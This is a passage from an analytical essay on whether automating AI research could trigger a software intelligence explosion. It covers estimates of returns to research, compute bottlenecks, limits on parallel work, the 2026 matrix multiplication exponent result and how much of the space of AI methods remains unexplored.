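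Anthropic released a model with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the company's trend bent, so the introduction of reasoning alone can't explain the timing. nostalgebraist's explanation requires the large scale-up of reinforcement learning to have come later than the first reasoning model, which is possible but isn't visible in public data. If that scale-up consisted mainly of extra compute, the explanation would also conflict with METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though a better method of reinforcement learning would be consistent with METR's view.

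Timing may also explain OpenAI's missing second break. dprkay notes from an OpenAI graph that the heaviest AI users among the company's researchers roughly doubled their usage between 10 July and 15 August 2026. If AI research agents became important at OpenAI only that summer, models released by July could hardly show the effect.

nostalgebraist's explanation seems to fit late 2025 at least as well as AI assistance does, and METR thinks that non-AI factors mattered more then. For the most recent months, METR's judgement rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't evaluate. The two explanations predict different trends. If the cause is a delayed gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic should stay on its new straight line or slow down as the gain runs out. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the slope should keep getting steeper, and a second break should appear at OpenAI.

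## What produces new methods: researchers, experiments and AI labour

How much AI can speed up AI research depends on what else the research needs. Economists treat discovery as a production process whose inputs are research labour and computation for experiments, and whose output is gains in algorithmic efficiency. A company that can run a million AI researchers will progress extremely fast if labour matters most, but if experiments matter most, many of those researchers will have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

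### Returns to research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equation of a kind common in growth economics. With k for the efficiency of a developer's methods and F for research effort, it reads

dk/dt = θ·k^φ·F^λ

The constant θ sets the general productivity of research. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

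Dividing both sides by k gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ·k^(φ−1)·F^λ. It stays constant only if F^λ grows as fast as k^(1−φ). With g_k and g_F for the two growth rates, that means λ·g_F = (1 − φ)·g_k, and therefore

r = g_k/g_F = λ/(1 − φ)

The ratio r measures the returns to research. At r = 1, doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, and at r = 2 it quadruples it. Each growth rate is the natural log of the yearly growth factor, so if efficiency triples each year while research inputs double, r = ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6.

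Once AI does the research, r = 1 becomes a threshold, because better methods then let the same chips run more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. For simplicity, take λ = 1 and ignore experiments. After that doubling, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

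At r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, so twice as many researchers need twice as long to finish it. At r = 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much work, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months at r = 0.5 | Months at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 4.2 |
| Third | 24 | 3 |
| Fourth | 48 | 2.1 |
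| Fifth | 96 | 1.5 |
| All five | 186 | 17 |

The same 32-fold gain takes less than a year and a half in one case and more than 15 years in the other. At r = 1, every doubling takes six months. A λ below 1 makes doubling times change more gradually, but the threshold stays at r = 1.

### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such an explosion is plausible. Soon after AI can do all AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress will speed up. It will then keep accelerating if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Forethought compares past efficiency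 gains with growth in the number of human researchers and concludes that this condition probably holds.

Efficiency gains vary a lot between fields. Forethought cites doubling times of four to six months for training translation systems, four months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, all from rough analyses of short periods. For language models it uses six months, roughly midway between 8 months for training and about 4 months for running costs, although the second figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Close to half of all classes of computer algorithms hardly improved on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had doubling times of under a year. A future kind of AI could therefore have a very different r.

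Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would produce more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in one year.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. The next table uses the formula to show how easily this happens. It gives r for three of the yearly efficiency gains discussed earlier, which are 1.6 from small experiments at fixed compute, 3 from statistical models, and Ho's guess of 10. The growth rates for research inputs are only illustrative.

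| Yearly efficiency gain | Inputs grow 1.5-fold a year | Inputs double | Inputs triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Analysts disagree about the inputs as well as the gain. Counting only researchers gives a lower growth rate than also counting experimental compute, which has grown faster. A headcount also leaves out spending on data. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data contributed more than better model recipes, and Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Crediting all of that progress to researchers makes r too high.

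The example with fixed chips also assumes that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli models the period before AI can do them all, when better technology lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks in this model are complements, so the remaining human tasks limit how much the other tasks contribute, and progress in capability can matter more than progress in efficiency.

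### Does discovery need a lot of compute?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists inputs that could run short and weaken the feedback loop: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, training and running AI researchers. Most of the debate has been about experiments.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett read the original paper, added up the FLOP of the models trained for it and recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. Nine innovations took almost no FLOP, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need no long training run to show that they work. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, a way of training one model across many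 chips, was developed on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have made with limited compute. They could have made about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and also about half with no more than eight H100s.

Compute requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Part of the growth probably reflects how much compute researchers had, not how much they needed. Barnett's totals also exclude failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed laboratories developed but did not disclose.

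In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the most important innovations need a lot of compute. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago separated compute-independent innovations, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the model is large. Three compute-independent innovations together gave a 3.5-fold gain on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Published estimates of the gain from compute-dependent innovations are 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to these innovations.

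One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint, so the benefit was hard to see. The method became important as models grew.

Barnett gives a minor change in normalisation the same weight as the transformer, so the finding that half of the innovations fit under a compute limit is little evidence of how much of the total gain would fit. Yet the transformer, which Josephson credits with most of the gain, needed less compute than most innovations on Barnett's list. Its inventors used a machine about 1% as fast as eight H100s. In experiments by Gundlach's team, it had a severalfold advantage over the LSTM at only 10^15 FLOP. A method can therefore be discoverable at small scale even if it is worth far more at large scale.

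Compute seems to matter more for validation, when a developer has to choose among many promising ideas. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Tom Davidson of Forethought has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress did not slow down as training runs grew and fewer experiments could come close to frontier scale. Josephson replies that today's "small" experiments run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, a vast amount of compute by earlier standards. That would explain why progress continued, but it also implies that laboratories can learn enough to keep making progress from experiments well below frontier scale. Josephson's evidence is also thin, because the team did not test each innovation at several scales and nearly all of the compute-dependent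 advances it found were the transformer and its derivatives.

DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with both accounts. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek made this progress with limited hardware, but according to Josephson, its most effective innovations work best at scale.

### Can labour replace compute?

If compute limits the number of experiments, more or better researchers might still help by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far labour can replace compute. The two can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but both are needed if it is below 1.

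Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and compute, weighted equally, and then multiplies its labour by 100. Research effort rises 30-fold if σ is 2, but it doesn't quite double if σ is 0.5, and no amount of extra labour could make it double. With σ below 1 and compute fixed, progress can explode only if φ is above 1, meaning that percentage gains get easier as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

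They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. With X for research compute, H for staff, w for wages and p for the price of compute, the equation is

ln(X/H) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

σ is large if companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per employee. The 27 yearly observations gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

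The second version of the equation assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The input is then research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, which adds a term for training compute. The estimate falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

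The two versions disagree because they measure different prices. Relative to a researcher's time, a FLOP became much cheaper over the decade, but frontier training runs grew so fast that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they need FLOP, they were switching to the input that had become cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. If they need frontier-scale experiments, they were spending more on the input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

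Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption. It also makes research compute per employee rise almost automatically with training compute, which leaves little variation that prices could account for in the second version. In the first version, σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

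Forethought suggests that better algorithms could get around the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train the frontier model, in the same proportion. If the developer uses that saving to train a more capable model with the same compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run stays the same. AI systems doing research could relax this limit by predicting large-scale results from small runs better than humans do, but Whitfill and Wu's model treats this skill as constant.

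### Ho's objection and Davidson's correction

Ho objects that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few old innovations that became more valuable as the compute used for final training runs grew, as the experiments on data, architecture and scale showed. In existing estimates of r, this gain is counted as a result of research effort. Training compute would hardly grow in a software intelligence explosion, so that part of the gain would disappear and r would be lower than estimates from historical data.

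Ho also thinks several earlier estimates of r were too low because they assumed threefold annual efficiency gains. Assuming tenfold gains with the same inputs multiplies r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. Ho considers the net effect unclear but now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%. Progress from better data, such as better tasks for reinforcement learning, may depend less on scale.

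Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the direction of Ho's argument but thinks the effect is small. The size of the effect depends on how much compute grows between when a method is discovered and when its gain is measured. In one of Davidson's examples, which uses invented numbers, a company discovers mixture-of-experts models when training runs use 10^22 FLOP and the gain is only 1.1x. It measures the gain when runs use 10^25 FLOP and finds that it is 4x.

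Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous one. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. To correct for scale, it would retest the 2026 methods at the 2025 level of compute:

| Comparison | Compute used with 2026 methods | Compute 2025 methods would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3 |
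| Corrected | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 |

These numbers are also invented, but we can roughly check them against the scaling slopes from Gundlach's team. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.39, so tripling the compute increases it by a factor of 1.5. In Davidson's example, the extra compute inflates the gain by a factor of 1.3. That allowance for scale dependence is fairly generous, because few later innovations seem to depend on scale as strongly as the transformer.

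Even so, a small correction can matter near the threshold. Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, lowering the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by 24%. An estimate of 1.6 would fall to 1.2, which is still explosive, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which is below the threshold. Davidson's argument also applies best to companies' internal measurements. Published estimates of r mostly rely on data that span many years of growth in compute, for which Ho's objection is stronger. The correction also changes only the measured gain, so it doesn't address a shortage of experiments.

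### Dividing the work among many AI researchers

In the production model, λ below 1 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, but each doubling still raises it by the same percentage. Enough researchers could therefore make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

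AI research has similar limits. Some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making each run much shorter. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans. This may be harder in one respect for copies of one model, because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

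Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, which determines how many researchers can work usefully at once. If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than AI technology itself, an explosion happens later and more gradually. If it improves more slowly than AI technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Trammell expects a large initial jump, because AI researchers can share code and records without years of training, but nobody has measured what happens after that.

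The length of training runs also limits how fast progress can accelerate. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. In the r = 2 example above, the third doubling takes three months and the fifth takes six weeks, but the largest training runs now last three to four months. A developer could shorten its runs with efficiency gains, as Forethought proposes, but couldn't use the same gains to train a better model.

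### OpenAI's suggestion about 2027

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He compared this with mathematics, where OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results at a loss of about 0.76. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and that its coding agent Codex has contributed to pretraining research.

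Pachocki presents this as a possibility and gives no probability. Mathematics may also be a poor guide, because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, whereas testing a new pretraining method requires training runs. The comparison works best for ideas that small runs can confirm. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, so AI labour may already matter, but the pace could double whether r is above or below 1.

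### Measurements that could settle the disagreement

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experiments are now the best way to get more evidence. The disagreements above suggest several, and AI companies are in the best position to run most of them.

To help estimate r, companies could, as Davidson asks, publish the gain from each year's methods at the previous year's compute, along with the growth in researchers, AI labour and experimental compute. A gain that stays large at fixed compute would answer Ho's objection, while one that mostly disappears would support it.

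Estimates of σ would improve if true yearly figures for research compute replaced the assumption of one third. A controlled experiment would be better still, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials. A company could give similar research teams different compute budgets and compare the efficiency gains they find. If teams with a tenth of the compute find nearly the same gains, labour can replace experiments.

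Josephson and Barnett disagree mainly about validation. Laboratories could test a fixed set of innovations at several scales and record how often their ranking at small scale matches their ranking at large scale. Weighting Barnett's 36 innovations by their gains would show whether the valuable ones took a lot of compute to find. Interviews with researchers could help estimate how much compute went into failed attempts.

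Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for the same length of time, and finding the point at which extra agents only duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast that point moves. NanoGPT runs are short and need little compute, so the result would mostly reflect the limits of coordination. Running the same experiment on larger models, with total compute fixed, would show how much of the benefit of extra agents remains when they have to share chips.

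## How much of the space of possible methods has been explored

Algorithmic progress could continue for a long time or jump suddenly if most good methods for building AI are still undiscovered, but it should slow down if researchers have already found most of them. Determining which is true would require a list of the possible methods, a way to score each one, and a proof or good estimate of the best achievable score, none of which AI research has in full.

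Theoretical computer science can sometimes prove how fast any algorithm for a problem can be. In November 2026 an OpenAI model did this for multiplying large matrices, with speed measured in arithmetic operations. The history of that problem is a useful comparison because experts misjudged for decades how much improvement was left.

### Matrix multiplication: a search that ended in a proof

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the standard way takes n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n to which any method can reduce the number of operations, up to arbitrarily small margins. It can't be below 2, because every method has to produce all n² entries of the answer.

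Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The saving compounds for larger matrices, because one can cut a matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a two-by-two matrix, and do the same inside each block. Doubling the matrix's width n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the exponent of n falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

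Bill Gasarch lists the later records in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). A selection:

| Date | ω is at most |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 |
| 1990 | 2.376 |
| 2012 | 2.37286 |
| 2024 | 2.37134 |
| August 2026 | 2.37118 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

Between 1990 and August 2026 the bound fell by only 0.005, and then it fell by 0.12 in a single step. Before that drop, the computer scientist François Le Gall had called the gains since 1987 "small and … extremely difficult to obtain" (Quanta Magazine, 2024).

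The long stagnation came from the limits of one technique, the laser method, which researchers had refined to set most of the records. *Matrix Multiplication*, a page from a collection of open problems, notes that even broad generalisations of the method could not get the exponent below about 2.308. OpenAI's model used a different argument, based on how polynomials multiply. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon turned that argument into an explicit algorithm.

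Other researchers showed that the new argument could not get below 9/4 either. Some third technique might still have done so, until OpenAI's proof of 24 November ruled that out. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof works by contradiction. It assumes that an algorithm beating 9/4 exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a type of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem limits how small such networks can get, and the repeated shrinking would break that limit, so the algorithm can't exist.

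The proof also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each size n, no matter how many additions are used. For n = 1,000, the minimum is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the standard method.

Most experts had expected a different answer. Shortly before the proof, Alman and Li (2026) wrote that researchers frequently conjecture ω = 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of it. He had expected that proving any lower bound above 2 would be about as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch admits it had never occurred to him that 2.25 might be proved optimal.

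After 36 years of tiny gains, the exponent could still fall by a third of the 0.37 needed to reach 2. Anyone who took the slow progress as a sign that little was left would have been wrong, and so were the people who expected the exponent to reach 2.

How natural a result looks isn't a reliable guide to whether it can be improved, either. In 1971 two mathematicians conjectured that computers could multiply n-digit numbers in about n·log n steps, and in 2019 others found such a method. OpenAI beat it by a tiny margin in 2026, even though n·log n had looked like a natural place to stop. Aaronson describes a similar surprise for the Fourier transform, where the standard method had stood since the 1960s until OpenAI found a faster one and a matching lower bound.

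Even the 9/4 theorem covers only methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or other quantities. Gasarch points out that nobody has proved the same limit for circuits that work on individual bits.

### What AI research lacks

Nobody can list the possible methods, because any program that learns from data is a candidate. Even the known options have too many combinations to test. A training recipe with 20 components and five choices for each has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, versions. Researchers can't test each component separately and add up the results. The experiments with old and new transformers showed that gains measured separately don't combine predictably.

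Scoring methods is easier, but the ranking of two methods can depend on the amount of compute, the test and the chips used. Testing everything near the frontier would also cost far too much.

The best achievable score is the largest gap. For predicting text, the average loss of any model is the sum of two parts:

L = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor. D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Researchers observe only L. Each new record low for L sets an upper limit on H, but no measurement sets a lower limit on it.

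A predictor that treats the digits of π as random has a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per digit, and counting frequencies won't reduce it, but a short program that calculates π predicts every digit with certainty. Human text could likewise contain regularities that today's models treat as noise, and no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given text.

The floor E in the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−a) can't be used to measure how much of the space of possible methods has been explored. It applies to only one method, and another method could have a lower floor. Ho and colleagues' data were also too noisy to estimate E.

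The uncertainty has large consequences. Suppose that a model has a loss of 0.76, roughly where OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that a developer wants to reach 0.70 with the same method. If a is 0.08, the extra compute depends on the floor as follows:

| Floor E | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times |
| 0.40 | 10 times |
| 0.60 | 360 times |
| 0.65 | 19,000 times |

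In practice, a higher assumed floor would also change the fitted exponent, which would reduce the differences somewhat. A plateau in the loss doesn't show where the floor is. Anyone who concluded from OpenAI's flat loss record in late 2025 that the loss was near its minimum would have been proved wrong within months.

Knowing H would still leave two questions open. The first is how much compute and data the best method would need to approach H. The 9/4 theorem answers that question for matrices, but such a theorem needs an exact definition of the task, and "the text that people write" doesn't have one. The second is what a model with a given loss could do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

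### Reasons to think that much is unexplored

The human brain is the best evidence that a very different way of learning exists. Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 150 million words. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed almost 70,000 times as many. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, notes that the brain has about 85 billion neurons but uses about as much power as an electric shaver. The brain seems to learn through many local changes, whereas deep networks update all their parameters from one global signal. People also retain old skills as they learn new ones, which neural networks often fail to do.

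The factor of 70,000 exaggerates the difference in algorithms. Children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, evolution shaped the brain before they were born, and no person knows as many facts as a language model. It is also unclear whether existing chips could run the brain's method efficiently. Hooker concludes only that deep networks may not be the only way forward.

Another reason is that **small-scale tests miss methods that only work at scale**. Researchers usually test ideas on small models and drop the ones that don't help. This can also hide mistakes like the one the Chinchilla rule corrected. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this mistake lasted for two years because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs. Larger runs may reveal other mistakes of this kind. On the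 other hand, researchers found this one fairly soon after it began to matter.

Hooker's main argument is that hardware determines which ideas succeed. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it does well because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Backpropagation, the procedure that still trains them, dates from the 1960s, and researchers combined it with convolutional networks for images in 1989. But the ordinary processors of the time were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Deep networks became practical only after researchers repurposed graphics chips developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

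Software also affected which methods researchers explored. Until the 1990s, AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited hand-written logical rules but made neural networks awkward to build.

Today's chips favor methods that consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Hooker's example of a method that recently lost out is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time.

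The LSTM may be another method that lost out because it didn't suit the available hardware. It processes text in order, which makes it hard to train on many processors at once. New Electronics' *A Bitter Lesson* describes xLSTM, a redesign that removes many of the obstacles to parallel training and that its developers have trained at 7 billion parameters. So a method that loses once can come back if someone adapts it to the hardware. Algorithms can also influence which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can design algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, and so create a market for those chips.

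One method's success can narrow the search for others. *The Post-Transformer Era*, by genfutures, quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's complaint that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". He said everyone started to do the same thing, and there were soon more companies than ideas.

These histories show that good ideas can go unused for a long time. We can't infer from them how many are going unused now, because we hear only about the ones that somebody eventually revived. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

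### Reasons to think that the large gains are mostly known

Competing developers have converged on similar designs. TheSequence's *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026) observes that almost every frontier model of 2026 still contains a transformer, often in a mixture-of-experts form. All of these developers have strong reasons to look for alternatives, because finding something ten times more efficient would give a company a huge advantage. But they read the same papers, hire from the same small group of people and buy similar chips, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same result from independent searches would be.

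Past gains suggest something similar, since most of them came from better data and a few scale-dependent changes. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look fairly alike. Perhaps there was little to gain from changing the design, or perhaps researchers hardly tried very different designs. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

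A more general argument is that if large gains were still available, people would have found them by now. It follows from Byrnes's view that researchers soon get close to the efficiency ceiling of any one approach, which Byrnes loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An opposing school holds that many improvements remain, together worth orders of magnitude, and that finding them will take thousands of person-years.

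Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first view, though not strongly. But that view explicitly excludes paradigm shifts, in which people start doing something different, so someone can hold it and still believe that most possible methods are unexplored.

There is some evidence against Byrnes's view even for existing approaches. Magic's 50-fold saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that a strong developer's recipe can still miss a very large gain, although closed laboratories may already have had much of it. Some of the best people in the field had worked on matrix multiplication for half a century when the exponent suddenly dropped, so it was a mistake to argue that someone would already have found such an improvement. The comparison doesn't settle much, because learning algorithms are a younger subject with more money behind it.

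Small variations on the transformer are probably the best-explored part of the space. The evidence supports very little confidence either way about designs that work on other principles.

### Who expects a different kind of system

TheSequence predicts that the next breakthroughs will come from improving the learning loop around the transformer, including its tasks, feedback and tools, rather than from replacing the architecture. The best argument for this view is the recent results from transformer-based systems. Besides the matrix result, Aaronson lists an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis and proofs by both OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, a central problem about how hard it is to compute polynomials. These results are hard to reconcile with claims that language models can only rearrange what people have already written.

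Sutskever takes a position in between, which TheSequence summarises as three periods: research until about 2020, scaling until 2025, and now research again, "with big computers".

Byrnes expects language models to be succeeded by a system that does not get its abilities from human-written training data. If built efficiently, it would need very little compute to go from a random starting state to human-level general intelligence. Researchers could then test ideas much faster than they can now, which is one reason Byrnes expects a sudden transition. Brains make such a system conceivable, but nobody has built even a weak version with the claimed efficiency.

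Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models learn to imitate people, while an intelligent system should have goals and keep learning from the results of its own actions. Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, would rather build systems that learn how the world works by predicting it in abstract terms. *Beyond scaling*, by auryth, reports that LeCun has bet $1.03 billion that models which produce text one token at a time are fundamentally wrong.

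Hooker has also become more sceptical of scaling. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises a later essay in which Hooker shows small recent models beating much larger old ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. This is good evidence that performance depends on more than size, but because both models are transformers, it is stronger evidence for the importance of data and training than for the need for a new kind of system.

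The two camps are partly addressing different questions. Present methods could be enough to automate most intellectual work even if they are a tiny, inefficient fraction of the methods possible. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence about whether present methods are enough, but they are almost no evidence about whether another method could do the same with a thousandth of the data.

### Estimating the unseen from repeated finds

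Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple estimate during their wartime codebreaking. If N is the number of finds so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once, then

chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

We can see why by removing one find from the collection and asking whether it would be new to someone who had only the others. It would be if no other find is of the same kind, which is true of n₁ of the N finds.

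Here is an invented list of 20 efficiency gains, sorted by the idea behind them:

| Idea | Times found |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training text | 6 |
| Mixture-of-experts designs | 4 |
| New optimizers | 3 |
| Attention that needs less memory | 2 |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | 2 |
| A new position encoding | 1 |
| A new tokenizer | 1 |
| A better order for the training text | 1 |

Three ideas occur only once among the 20 gains, so the estimated chance that the next gain comes from a new idea is 3/20, or 15%. With so few gains, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

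The estimate also depends on how the analyst groups the finds. If the last three rows count as one idea, "small changes to the set-up", no idea occurs only once and the estimate falls to zero. If the six ways of filtering text count as six ideas, nine ideas occur once and the estimate rises to 45%. Nobody has rules for telling research ideas apart like the fairly good ones biologists have for species.

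The formula assumes that each find is an independent draw from a fixed set of probabilities. Research violates this in several ways:

- **Researchers copy each other.** One success with mixture-of-experts models leads to many more papers about them. This adds repeats and makes the field look better explored than it is.
- **Journals and conferences reward novelty.** People who rediscover a known idea often don't publish it, which removes repeats and makes the field look less explored.
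- **Companies keep finds secret.** Several laboratories may know an idea that appears once in public, or not at all.
- **The probabilities change.** New chips, larger training runs and AI researchers make some ideas much easier to find than before.

Matrix multiplication shows how misleading the last problem can make an estimate. If the records from 1990 to 2024 are sorted by general technique, nearly all of them use the laser method. The estimated chance of finding a new kind of technique would therefore have been close to zero shortly before one was found.

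Even with ideal data, the estimate gives only the chance that the next find is new. It doesn't give the number of undiscovered ideas, since a 15% chance could be spread over three ideas or three million. It also counts a new tokenizer and the transformer equally, although the future of AI depends on how valuable the undiscovered ideas are. At most, the method can show whether a particular community, searching in its usual way, has begun to find the same ideas again.

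### What automated searches have found

Automated search could reduce some of these problems, because a machine can log every attempt, including the failures. Older systems for neural architecture search could choose only from components that people had listed beforehand. Newer ones use language models to write the code for new designs.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, ASI-Arch, and used it on linear attention. An ordinary transformer compares each token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

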